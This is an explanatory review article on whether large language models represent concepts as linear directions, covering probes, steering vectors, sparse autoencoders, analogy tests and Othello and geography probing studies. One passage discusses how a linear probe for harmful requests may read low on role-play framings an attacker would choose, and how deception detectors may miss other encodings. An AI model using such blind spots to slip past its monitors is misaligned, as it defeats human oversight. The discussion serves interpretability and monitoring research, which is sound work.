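# Are concepts in large language models represented linearly? The evidence from feature dictionaries and steering

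## Activations, directions and features

The linear representation hypothesis proposes that neural networks, and large language models in particular, represent a concept such as "plural", "French" or "harmful request" as a direction in the space of numbers that the model computes between input and output. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, rely heavily on the hypothesis because, if it is right, they can detect, strengthen or remove a concept with very simple arithmetic. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have all published relevant experiments on large models. Other researchers have found concepts that do not seem to fit. The name covers claims ranging from "some concepts correspond to directions" to "all of them do".

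### How a model turns text into vectors

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Such a list is called a vector, and its dimension is the number of entries. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through many layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. The embedding of "bank" is the same in "she sat on the river bank" as in a text about mortgages, but after a few layers the token's vector can also carry information about the river. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

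A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result. If *h*₀ is the embedding of a token and *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are the computations of the successive layers, then

*h*₁ = *h*₀ + *F*₁(*h*₀), *h*₂ = *h*₁ + *F*₂(*h*₁), …

and the last vector in the series is the embedding plus everything that any layer has added since. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless some layer cancels it. Apart from a rescaling step, each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, in which every output is a weighted sum of the stream's entries, and puts its result back through another. In small models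 the stream has hundreds of dimensions, in large ones tens of thousands.

An activation is the vector in the residual stream at one layer for one token. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a 100-token paragraph produces 9,600 activations if we count one per token after each layer. The debate over linear representation is almost entirely about these vectors.

There is little reason to expect a single entry of a residual stream activation, such as the 512th number, to stand for anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate all the matrices that connect to it in the same way, and get a model with different numbers in every entry and exactly the same behaviour. The rotation preserves the arrangement of the vectors relative to one another, which is why researchers look for directions.

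### Measuring and moving along a direction

A vector with three entries is an arrow from the origin to a point in three-dimensional space. Its length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the activation (2, 1, 0) has length √5, or about 2.24. A vector's direction is where its arrow points, regardless of length, and the convention is to write it as a unit vector, which has length 1. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a unit vector because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

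To measure an activation along a direction, one takes the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Here that gives

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0.

When one of the vectors has length 1, this number is how far the other extends along it. If the direction stands for "this text is in French", the activation has a French reading of 2.0. A much longer activation can have a lower reading. For example, (−1, 0, 5) has length 5.1 but has a French reading of −0.6, because nearly all of its length is in other directions.

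Adding three times the direction to the first activation gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 0), whose reading is 2.28 + 2.72 = 5.0. The reading rises by exactly 3, whatever the starting activation, because a unit vector's dot product with itself is 1. Subtracting the direction twice from (2, 1, 0) removes the activation's component along it, leaving (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose reading is 0.

Adding three units of the French direction also changes the reading along any other direction that is not perpendicular to it. The direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) is perpendicular, so the reading along it stays at 1.0. But suppose a second feature, "formal register", lies along (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the French direction is 0.8, so the addition raises the formality reading by 2.4, from 1.0 to 3.4. Three features in three dimensions could all be kept perpendicular, which would avoid the problem. But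 a large model may hold far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and then some overlap is unavoidable.

This arithmetic works for any vector and any direction, including a direction drawn at random. It guarantees that the reading goes from 2.0 to 5.0, but not that a high reading means the text is French. It also doesn't guarantee that the model will answer in French, because the later layers that receive the altered activation are not linear as a whole. Only experiments on a particular model can establish whether either is true.

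Three tools use this arithmetic. A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with the weights fitted on labelled examples to predict whether, or how strongly, a feature is present. "Feature" here means any property of the input that the model represents internally, in whatever form. A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to activations while the model runs to change its output. Researchers often compute it as a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples that show the concept minus the average on examples that do not. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It also learns the dictionary itself, so researchers do not have to name the concepts beforehand.

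Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to track your tangent space* that probes and sparse autoencoders share a basic structure. Both apply a linear map to the activation, intended to produce something more interpretable, and they differ mainly in the training signal for that map.

### King, queen and the first evidence

The idea that meaning might lie along directions predates the transformer. It comes from word vectors, which give each word a single fixed vector regardless of context, much like the embedding table above. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took such vectors from a small neural language model they had trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a point very close to "queen". The step from "apple"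 to "apples" was roughly the same as the step from "car" to "cars". They had trained the network only to predict text. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms ("good" is to "better" as "rough" is to what?), the method got almost 40% right, where guessing would have got a small fraction of one percent.

Scores on what had become the standard analogy test soon rose. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) tried to identify what a training method needs to produce "linear directions of meaning", and designed one accordingly. Their best vectors, which had 300 dimensions and were trained on 42 billion tokens of text, answered 75% of the test's 19,544 questions correctly.

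Part of that success came from the way researchers ran the test. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, noticed that most studies excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the word nearest to the computed point was the starting word in 93% of cases. For example, if one starts from "scream" and adds the step from "debug" to "debugging", the nearest word is usually still "scream". For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the singular noun, without adding any step, gave the right answer 70% of the time. A correct answer was therefore weak evidence of a consistent direction.

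The choice of questions also raised accuracy. The standard test covered few relations, and more than half of its questions about meaning concerned capitals and their countries. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger and more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. The GloVe vectors trained for that paper scored 80.4% on the old test but only 28.5% on BATS. This is a fairer comparison than the usual one with the original 75%, which came from different vectors. Accuracy fell because the new questions covered relations that a constant step does not capture.

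A follow-up by the same three researchers, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, shows which relations those were. This is how often the standard method gave the right answer with GloVe vectors:

| Type of relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 59.9% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 31.5% |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 10.9% |
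| Word formation | bake : baker | 10.2% |

Low accuracy need not mean that the information is missing. Drozd and colleagues tried a method that learns from many example pairs instead of one. It fits a classifier to recognise the kind of word wanted (a capital city, a noun in "-ness") and then picks a member of that class that lies close to the starting word. With vectors from word2vec, an alternative to GloVe, this method raised accuracy on word formation from 11.2% to 45.6%. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is linear because it takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, as a linear probe does. So a class of words could be recognisable along a direction even where no single step carried each word to its partner, and evidence for one of these two senses of "linear" is not evidence for the other.

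There is also some evidence for the stricter sense. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) compared the steps between true pairs, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing, with the steps between shuffled pairs, such as France to Beijing. If the vectors merely kept countries in one region and capitals in another, the true steps would be no more parallel than the shuffled ones. In several popular sets of word vectors they were more parallel, although in the word2vec vectors the similarity between steps was generally small. The regularity in word vectors is therefore real, but much weaker and less consistent than the king-and-queen example suggests.

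### Features as directions

The idea passed into research on large language models chiefly through Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from Anthropic and Harvard. It splits the assumption in two. The first half is that one can break an activation down into features that make sense independently of each other. The second is that each feature has its own direction. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their directions are *W*₁ and *W*₂, the activation is

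*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂,

with a further term for every other feature present. The claim of linearity covers only this last step, from features to activation. Working out from raw text whether a request is harmful can take any amount of nonlinear computation; the hypothesis is about the form in which the model keeps the result.

The paper's main argument for expecting this form is that most of the computation in a neural network consists of weighted sums. If a feature lies along a direction, a unit in the next layer can pick it out with one weighted sum, whereas a feature represented nonlinearly would take several layers to recover. Linear representation should also help a network generalize to new cases. Elhage and colleagues grant that nonlinear representations are possible, but their intuition is that these are generally inefficient for networks.

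These are reasons to expect linearity, and the paper's own experiments could add little more about large models because they used very small networks and artificial data. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". As evidence that networks tend to represent features as directions, they cited earlier findings, including the king-and-queen result.

The premise still spread quickly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They credit the 2022 paper with the rise. They also find that a substantial share of the work cites the hypothesis as a reason for using probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders without testing it.

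It is an open question whether a large model represents a concept along a fixed direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions*, a 2026 paper, describes the "fixed-direction assumption" that there is one direction along which the reading rises steadily with the presence of the property. For users of these tools, the same direction would have to work across topics, phrasings and languages.

Whether a concept has the same direction in every context matters for monitoring. Suppose a company fits a probe for harmful requests on plainly worded examples and runs it on all its traffic. If the direction stays the same, the probe will also catch a harmful request framed as a role-play. If the direction changes with the framing, the probe's reading may be low on the very prompts an attacker would choose. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* that a direction learned in one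 context often fails in another, and they give two possible reasons. The direction may capture something that merely accompanied the concept in the training examples, in which case better examples would help. Or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts, in which case no single direction will work.

Controlling a model has the same weakness, because a vector that suppresses deception in one setting might do nothing in another, or might affect an unrelated feature that lies in the same direction. Similarly, an auditor who finds a dictionary's entry for "deception" inactive can conclude little if the model also represents deception in ways that the entry misses.

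Lee and colleagues note that results obtained with linear methods remain valid as observations about the models and data in question even where the hypothesis fails. A probe that works on a company's actual traffic would still be useful for that traffic, but the company would lose a reason to trust it on untested inputs.

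## The separate claims called "linear representation"

Researchers can mean at least five different things when they say that a model represents a concept linearly. Let *h* be an activation and *x* the strength of a feature, such as how formal a text is.

1. Reading: a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant, recovers the strength, so that *w*·*h* + *b* ≈ *x*.
2. Writing: adding a fixed vector *v* to the activation changes that feature in the model's output and leaves every other feature alone.
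3. Addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their separate vectors.
4. Scaling: a stronger feature contributes the same vector, only longer.
5. One dimension: each feature needs a single direction, never a plane or a larger subspace.

Probes rely on the reading claim and steering vectors on the writing claim. Chris Olah named the next two claims "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah was correcting the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which gave every feature its own direction and so combined the idea that features add and scale with the idea that each one is one-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) prompted the correction by finding features that seem to need two dimensions. Olah considers adding and scaling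 far more important, because most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features need several dimensions, but must go "back to the drawing board" if features do not add and scale.

### Reading and writing take different vectors

Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation for each unit of "mentions a cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of "happy tone". A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happiness of 3 then has the activation

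2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4).

Measuring along the cat direction gives 3.8, almost twice the true strength of 2.0, because the happy vector points partly the same way. To isolate the cat feature, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the cat vector (1, 0) and 0 with the happy vector (0.6, 0.8). The only such vector is (1, −0.75), and its dot product with the activation (3.8, 2.4) is 3.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 2.0. The corresponding vector for happiness is (0, 1.25), which gives 3.0.

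Adding the cat reader, (1, −0.75), as a steering vector raises the cat reading by 1.56 but also lowers happiness by 0.94. Adding the writing vector, (1, 0), raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves happiness unchanged. So a probe's weights are generally the wrong vector to steer with, even when the probe is perfect.

The examples of the cat and the happy tone come from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), which uses them to make the same point. The paper shows that linear reading requires each feature's writing vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readers. The writing vectors can be far from perpendicular to one another.

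Features can also add and scale perfectly even when no linear probe can recover them. Suppose a third feature, "formal", lies along (0, 1), and only one of the three features is ever present at a time. A linear probe for happiness must now give 0 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The only vector that does so is (0, 0), which also gives 0 on happy texts. The feature can still be identified by checking which of the three directions the activation points in, but that is a nonlinear step.

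Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a large model needs to store its features. Suppose it has *m* possible features, of which at most *k* are present in any one text. If any method of decoding is allowed, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. If a linear probe has to recover every feature, the number needed is roughly proportional to *k*², so doubling *k* about quadruples the dimensions required instead of doubling them. Assuming that features can be read linearly is therefore stronger than assuming that they add together, although *Toy Models of Superposition* moved from one assumption to the other as if they were the same.

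### Strength and dimension

A model could mark formality by rotating a vector of fixed length, with (1, 0) for casual text, (0.71, 0.71) for neutral text and (0, 1) for formal text. Scaling fails because all three vectors have length 1, but formality can still be read linearly, since the second entry minus the first gives −1, 0 and 1.

Writing formality by adding a fixed vector fails because the step from casual to neutral is (−0.29, 0.71), while the step from neutral to formal is (−0.71, 0.29). Adding the first step twice to the vector for a casual text gives (0.42, 1.42), which the model never produces for any level of formality. The probe still outputs 1, the same value as for a formal text, so a researcher who checked only the probe would think the steering had worked.

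A feature can also obey scaling but need two dimensions. Suppose a model stores the day of the week as an angle in a plane, and how clearly the text refers to that day as the distance from the origin. All mentions of Monday then give vectors that point the same way, but clear mentions give longer ones than ambiguous mentions. Olah counts this as linear. Each day has its own ray from the origin, so a probe for Monday needs only one direction. The definition rules out features whose meaning changes as the vector gets longer. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports steering vectors in ordinary language models that violate both the scaling and addition claims.

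### Formation and use

Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the activation contains the information. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which is the path from the text to the activation, from its use, which is the path from the activation to the output. A model may encode the formality of a text in a linearly readable form without that information ever affecting its output. Probes therefore provide evidence about formation, while only interventions, which alter the activation and measure the effect on the output, can test use.

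*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a 2026 paper on models that control robots from images and instructions, draws finer distinctions. "Weak decodability" means that a probe works on new examples of the kind it was fitted on. "Strong decodability" means that the same probe, without refitting, still gives the right value when someone deliberately changes the input. Steerability means that shifting the activation until the probe gives the value for the changed input makes the model act as it would have on that input.

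Published results are mixed. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines language models' errors on medical tasks. Linear probes could read the relevant signal, but adding a fixed vector did not correct the errors. Erasing the signal lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model was using it and that the probe had not just picked up a correlate. The paper attributes the steering failure to the direction being entangled with the rest of the computation for the task, so that pushing along it disturbs other things too.

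*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse case for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. Some of these vectors steered the model with more than 90% accuracy, even though applying the model's own output layer directly to them produced an incoherent set of words. The paper interprets the vectors as carrying instructions for a computation, not its answer. This is weaker evidence against the reading claim than the title suggests, because a probe trained to decode the vectors might succeed where the output layer fails.

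### The causal inner product

There is one place in a model where theory ties reading and writing together. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study the very last step, where the model turns its final activation λ into probabilities for the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector γ, its unembedding, and the model scores the token by the dot product λ·γ. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the log-odds between two words are

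log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The difference between the two words' vectors therefore gives a linear readout of the choice between them. This is arithmetic and would hold even in an untrained model. The empirical claim is that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" and to the differences for all the other pairs, so that one vector distinguishes male from female in every pair.

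A steering vector for male/female should raise the male/female reading but not change the readings of concepts that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change in both ways at once. The steering vector must be perpendicular to the readings of every concept separable from gender, as (1, 0) was in the cat example.

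They then look for a geometry in which a concept's reader and its writer become the same vector. An inner product is a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number, from which lengths and angles follow, and the dot product is only one such rule. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes the readers of causally separable concepts perpendicular. If enough separable concepts exist, they prove, it also converts every reader into its writer. In the cat example, one rule that does this uses the matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by the cat reader (1, −0.75) gives

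(1.36 − 0.36, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0),

which is the cat's writing vector. It turns (0, 1.25) into (0.6, 0.8) in the same way.

For a real model, they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how the entries vary together across the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the space, or rescaling it so that the vectors spread equally in all directions. They justify this on the grounds that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Other choices meet the same conditions, and they have no principle for preferring this one.

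They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. Most were relations from the BATS analogy test. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the differences between word pairs aligned with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random pairs did. This standard is more lenient than that of the analogy test, which required the exact word. The French/Spanish direction also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male/female direction did not. Adding the male/female vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In a similar test, adding the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" and barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

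All of this concerns the final layer, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. Yet in the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this. A paper that cites the causal inner product to justify a probe at layer 15 is therefore relying on a proof about a different layer. The method also needs pairs of single words that differ in only one concept. No such pairs are readily available for sycophancy or the Golden Gate Bridge, and even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, since they are also adjacent ranks in a pack of cards.

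### Random concepts look much the same

Under the estimated inner product, the vectors for most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another, as the theory predicted for separable concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues, extended the prediction to hierarchies. For example, the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and it approximately was in Google's small Gemma-2B model.

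In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the follow-up's code on concepts that should not show its perpendicular pattern. The pattern still appeared for five made-up categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects. It also appeared for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. The researchers even found it after replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

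Part of the reason is whitening, which makes the vocabulary's vectors as close to perpendicular as the space allows. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where whitening makes the letters exactly perpendicular. If we call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and give the category the vector *a* + *b* + *c*, its dot product with the difference *a* − *b* is 1 − 1 = 0. So even a meaningless category is perpendicular to the difference between its members, as the theory of hierarchies requires.

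The number of dimensions explains the rest. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 0 when they are perpendicular, and for random vectors in *n* dimensions its typical size is 1/√*n*. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, which gives about 0.02. We should therefore expect a cosine near zero from concepts that have nothing to do with the model.

After this control, perpendicularity is no longer evidence that a model organises its concepts in the way the theory describes. The control does not affect the steering results, or the finding that word pairs for the same concept are roughly parallel, which Park and colleagues had compared with random pairs from the start. Chance also does not explain why some concepts were not perpendicular, as verb forms had noticeable inner products with other verb forms, and language pairs with other language pairs. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models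 Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that language models do separate broad categories from fine ones in a regular way, but that one can predict the pattern from how often words appear near each other, without assuming exactly perpendicular concept directions.

### When two representations count as the same

This dispute is partly about which angles and lengths are meaningful. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that changes other than rotating the whole space can also leave a model's behaviour the same. Suppose we double the first entry of every activation in the cat example and have the next layer halve it before doing anything else. The output stays the same. The writing vectors are now (2, 0) and (1.2, 0.8), and the cat reader is now (0.5, −0.75). The reader still gives 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy one,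 but the angle between the writing vectors has shrunk from 53° to 34°.

If a matrix *A* changes every activation from *h* to *Ah*, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, while a probe *w* becomes *A*⁻ᵀ*w*, the inverse transpose of *A* applied to *w*. Both have the same number of entries, so software can compare them or swap one for the other without raising an error. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under all such changes unless one first picks an inner product.

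They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, whose members differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. The more changes one regards as mere redescription, the fewer properties one can attribute to the model:

| Representations count as the same if they differ by a shift and | What one can then meaningfully report |
|---|---|
| any invertible linear map | a probe's readings, constant steps between word pairs, the dimension of a subspace |
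| a rotation and a uniform rescaling | the above, plus angles and cosine similarity |
| a rotation only | the above, plus lengths, the size of a steering intervention and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder |

A single study can shift from one row to another. Yao and colleagues' main example is work by Arditi and colleagues on why chat models refuse requests. That team computed one difference-of-means vector, whose length mattered when they added it to activations, but not when they removed the activations' component along its direction. Both interventions worked, and the team reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, though the interventions rest on different assumptions about what counts as the same representation.

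How much freedom there is depends on the part of the model. Attention compares a "query" vector for one token with "key" vectors for others. In the standard design, one can stretch all the queries along one direction and shrink all the keys along it by the same factor without changing the output. This can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine is not determined by what the model computes. This freedom does not affect the residual stream, so it is no reason to distrust angles there. The doubling in the cat example would also usually change the output in a real residual stream, because the rescaling step before each layer depends on the activation's length.

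An obvious objection is that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, even if other weights could have done the same job. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone making a more general claim should show that the angles recur across training runs, which researchers seldom do. Their framework also does not determine which claims are true. It recasts the argument between Park and Golechha as a question about which inner product supports the finding of perpendicularity, and answering that still requires controls like the nonsense categories.

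### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis, a distinction that Lee and colleagues adopt. The strong form is that neural networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, and the weak form is that they represent some of them that way.

A single exception is enough to refute the strong form. Lee and colleagues cite two: days of the week that lie on a circle, and a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, that stores positions in a sequence as something like the layers of an onion. How much these weaken the claim depends on which version is meant. A circle refutes "one direction per feature" but is compatible with a version that allows planes. A defender can also reply, sometimes correctly, that the researchers looked for the wrong feature. In a model trained on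 records of the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white, but almost perfectly at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. So even the strong form can be tested only after someone has specified what counts as a feature.

The objection to the weak form is that no result could refute it, because any feature that turns out to be nonlinear can be excluded from the "some". That is true, but a single good example is enough to confirm the weak form, and male/female in LLaMA-2 is a reasonable candidate. The weak form is better regarded as an established finding with very little content. It doesn't justify trusting a probe for deception, for example, because deception may not be one of the "some features".

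Evidence from one case also doesn't carry over easily to another. Lee and colleagues point out that two studies of "gender" may have tested different things, such as turning "king" into "queen" in one and a biased continuation of a sentence about a nurse in the other. Models also keep changing, so a result about one may be weak evidence about its successor.

They propose narrower claims. A testable claim should specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, how much error it tolerates, and whether it concerns formation or use. For instance, one might claim that at layer 20 of a certain model, a linear probe detects angry customers in a certain collection of customer-service chats with an error rate of at most 5%. The corresponding claim about use would be that a specified change to the activation makes the model reply as it would to an angry customer. Tests could show either claim to be false.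 However, a success covers only that one combination, and the definition doesn't explain why some combinations are linear and others are not.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) keeps the strong form and derives predictions from it. The paper assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of a few vectors from one large dictionary, with directions distinct enough that the features remain recoverable. It proves that if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a single text. Sparse autoencoders trained on such activations should then find the most common features first and keep them as their dictionaries grow.

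They checked this on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With a standard method that picks out the directions of greatest variation, most comparisons showed no shared directions, and none showed more than 15%. The theory's riskiest prediction was that broad features that vanish as a dictionary grows, replaced by narrower ones, would return in still larger dictionaries, and in some cases they did.

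These are real tests because they could have failed, and many researchers would have expected them to. But the theory predicts only that "many" features will persist. Persistence of 70% counts as a success, and it is unclear whether 40% would have counted as a failure. A stable dictionary is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because regularities in the text could make different dictionaries agree even if the model's activations were not exact sums of features.

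## Reading concepts out with linear probes

To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs a model on labelled examples and saves one activation for each, usually at the last token of a name or sentence. For a quantity such as latitude, the standard method is ridge regression. It picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

Σ (*y* − *w*·*h* − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²,

where *h* is an activation and *y* its label. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. For a yes-or-no property, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability.

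The researcher then scores the probe on examples that weren't used to fit it. This matters because a probe has one weight per activation entry, or 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. A probe with more weights than training examples can almost always fit their labels exactly, even if the labels are random.

### Controls

A good score on new examples still has two possible explanations. The model may represent the property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from simpler features in the activation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity. If a probe gets 97% on real parts of speech and 90% on arbitrary ones, much of its score comes from its own capacity. In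 their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is a reason to prefer linear probes whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true.

But this control can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based method that scored 94% on real part-of-speech labels and 74% on arbitrary ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on arbitrary labels must come from the probe. Each word keeps the same arbitrary label, and activations contain information about which word they belong to, so some of that success may come from the activations.

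Other controls target a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 probes it reports beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

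Two more controls are to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and to compare the linear probe with a nonlinear one. Both mattered in a dispute about a board game.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, yet just 0.01% of its top predictions for the next move were illegal.

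Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% on an untrained copy of the network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model but instead labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

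| What the probe predicts | Type of probe | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| black, white or empty | linear | 62.2–75.0% |
| black, white or empty | nonlinear | 63.4–98.7% |
| mine, yours or empty | linear | 90.9–99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gets 61.8%.

A little algebra shows how all three rows can be true. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. For any weighted sum *am* + *bt* + *k*, the values for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*k*, and so do the values for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The weighted sum therefore can't be higher for both black cases than for both white ones. Even if a model stored *m* and *t* along perfect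 directions, a linear probe would fail to get colour from them, while a nonlinear probe could multiply the two.

"Mine" and "yours" are also the more natural features for this model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that a player can work out the legal moves from which discs are their own and which are the opponent's, without knowing who plays black.

So a failed probe is evidence only against the feature as the researcher labelled it. Relabelling until a linear probe succeeds would prove little, but Nanda and colleagues also tested the new labels by intervening on the model. They added the probe's directions to the activations to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

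### Place and time

The Othello model is tiny and its world has 64 squares. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and timelines in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran tens of thousands of names through each model and fitted ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. These are the results for the largest model:

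| Names of | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

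R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. The error for a name is the fraction of other names whose predictions are closer to that name's true point than its own prediction is, so random predictions would score 0.5.

Nonlinear probes did almost no better than linear ones, so a weighted sum recovers about as much as a small network can. Model size probably matters too. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had found only limited geographic information, but its largest model had 345 million parameters.

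The last column addresses a more serious worry, that the geography is in the probe's weights and not in the model. Suppose the model has no map, only separate directions for "in France", "in Japan" and so on. A probe for latitude could weight the first by 46 and the second by 36, placing everything in France at 46 degrees north, and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out when fitting the probes, and did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

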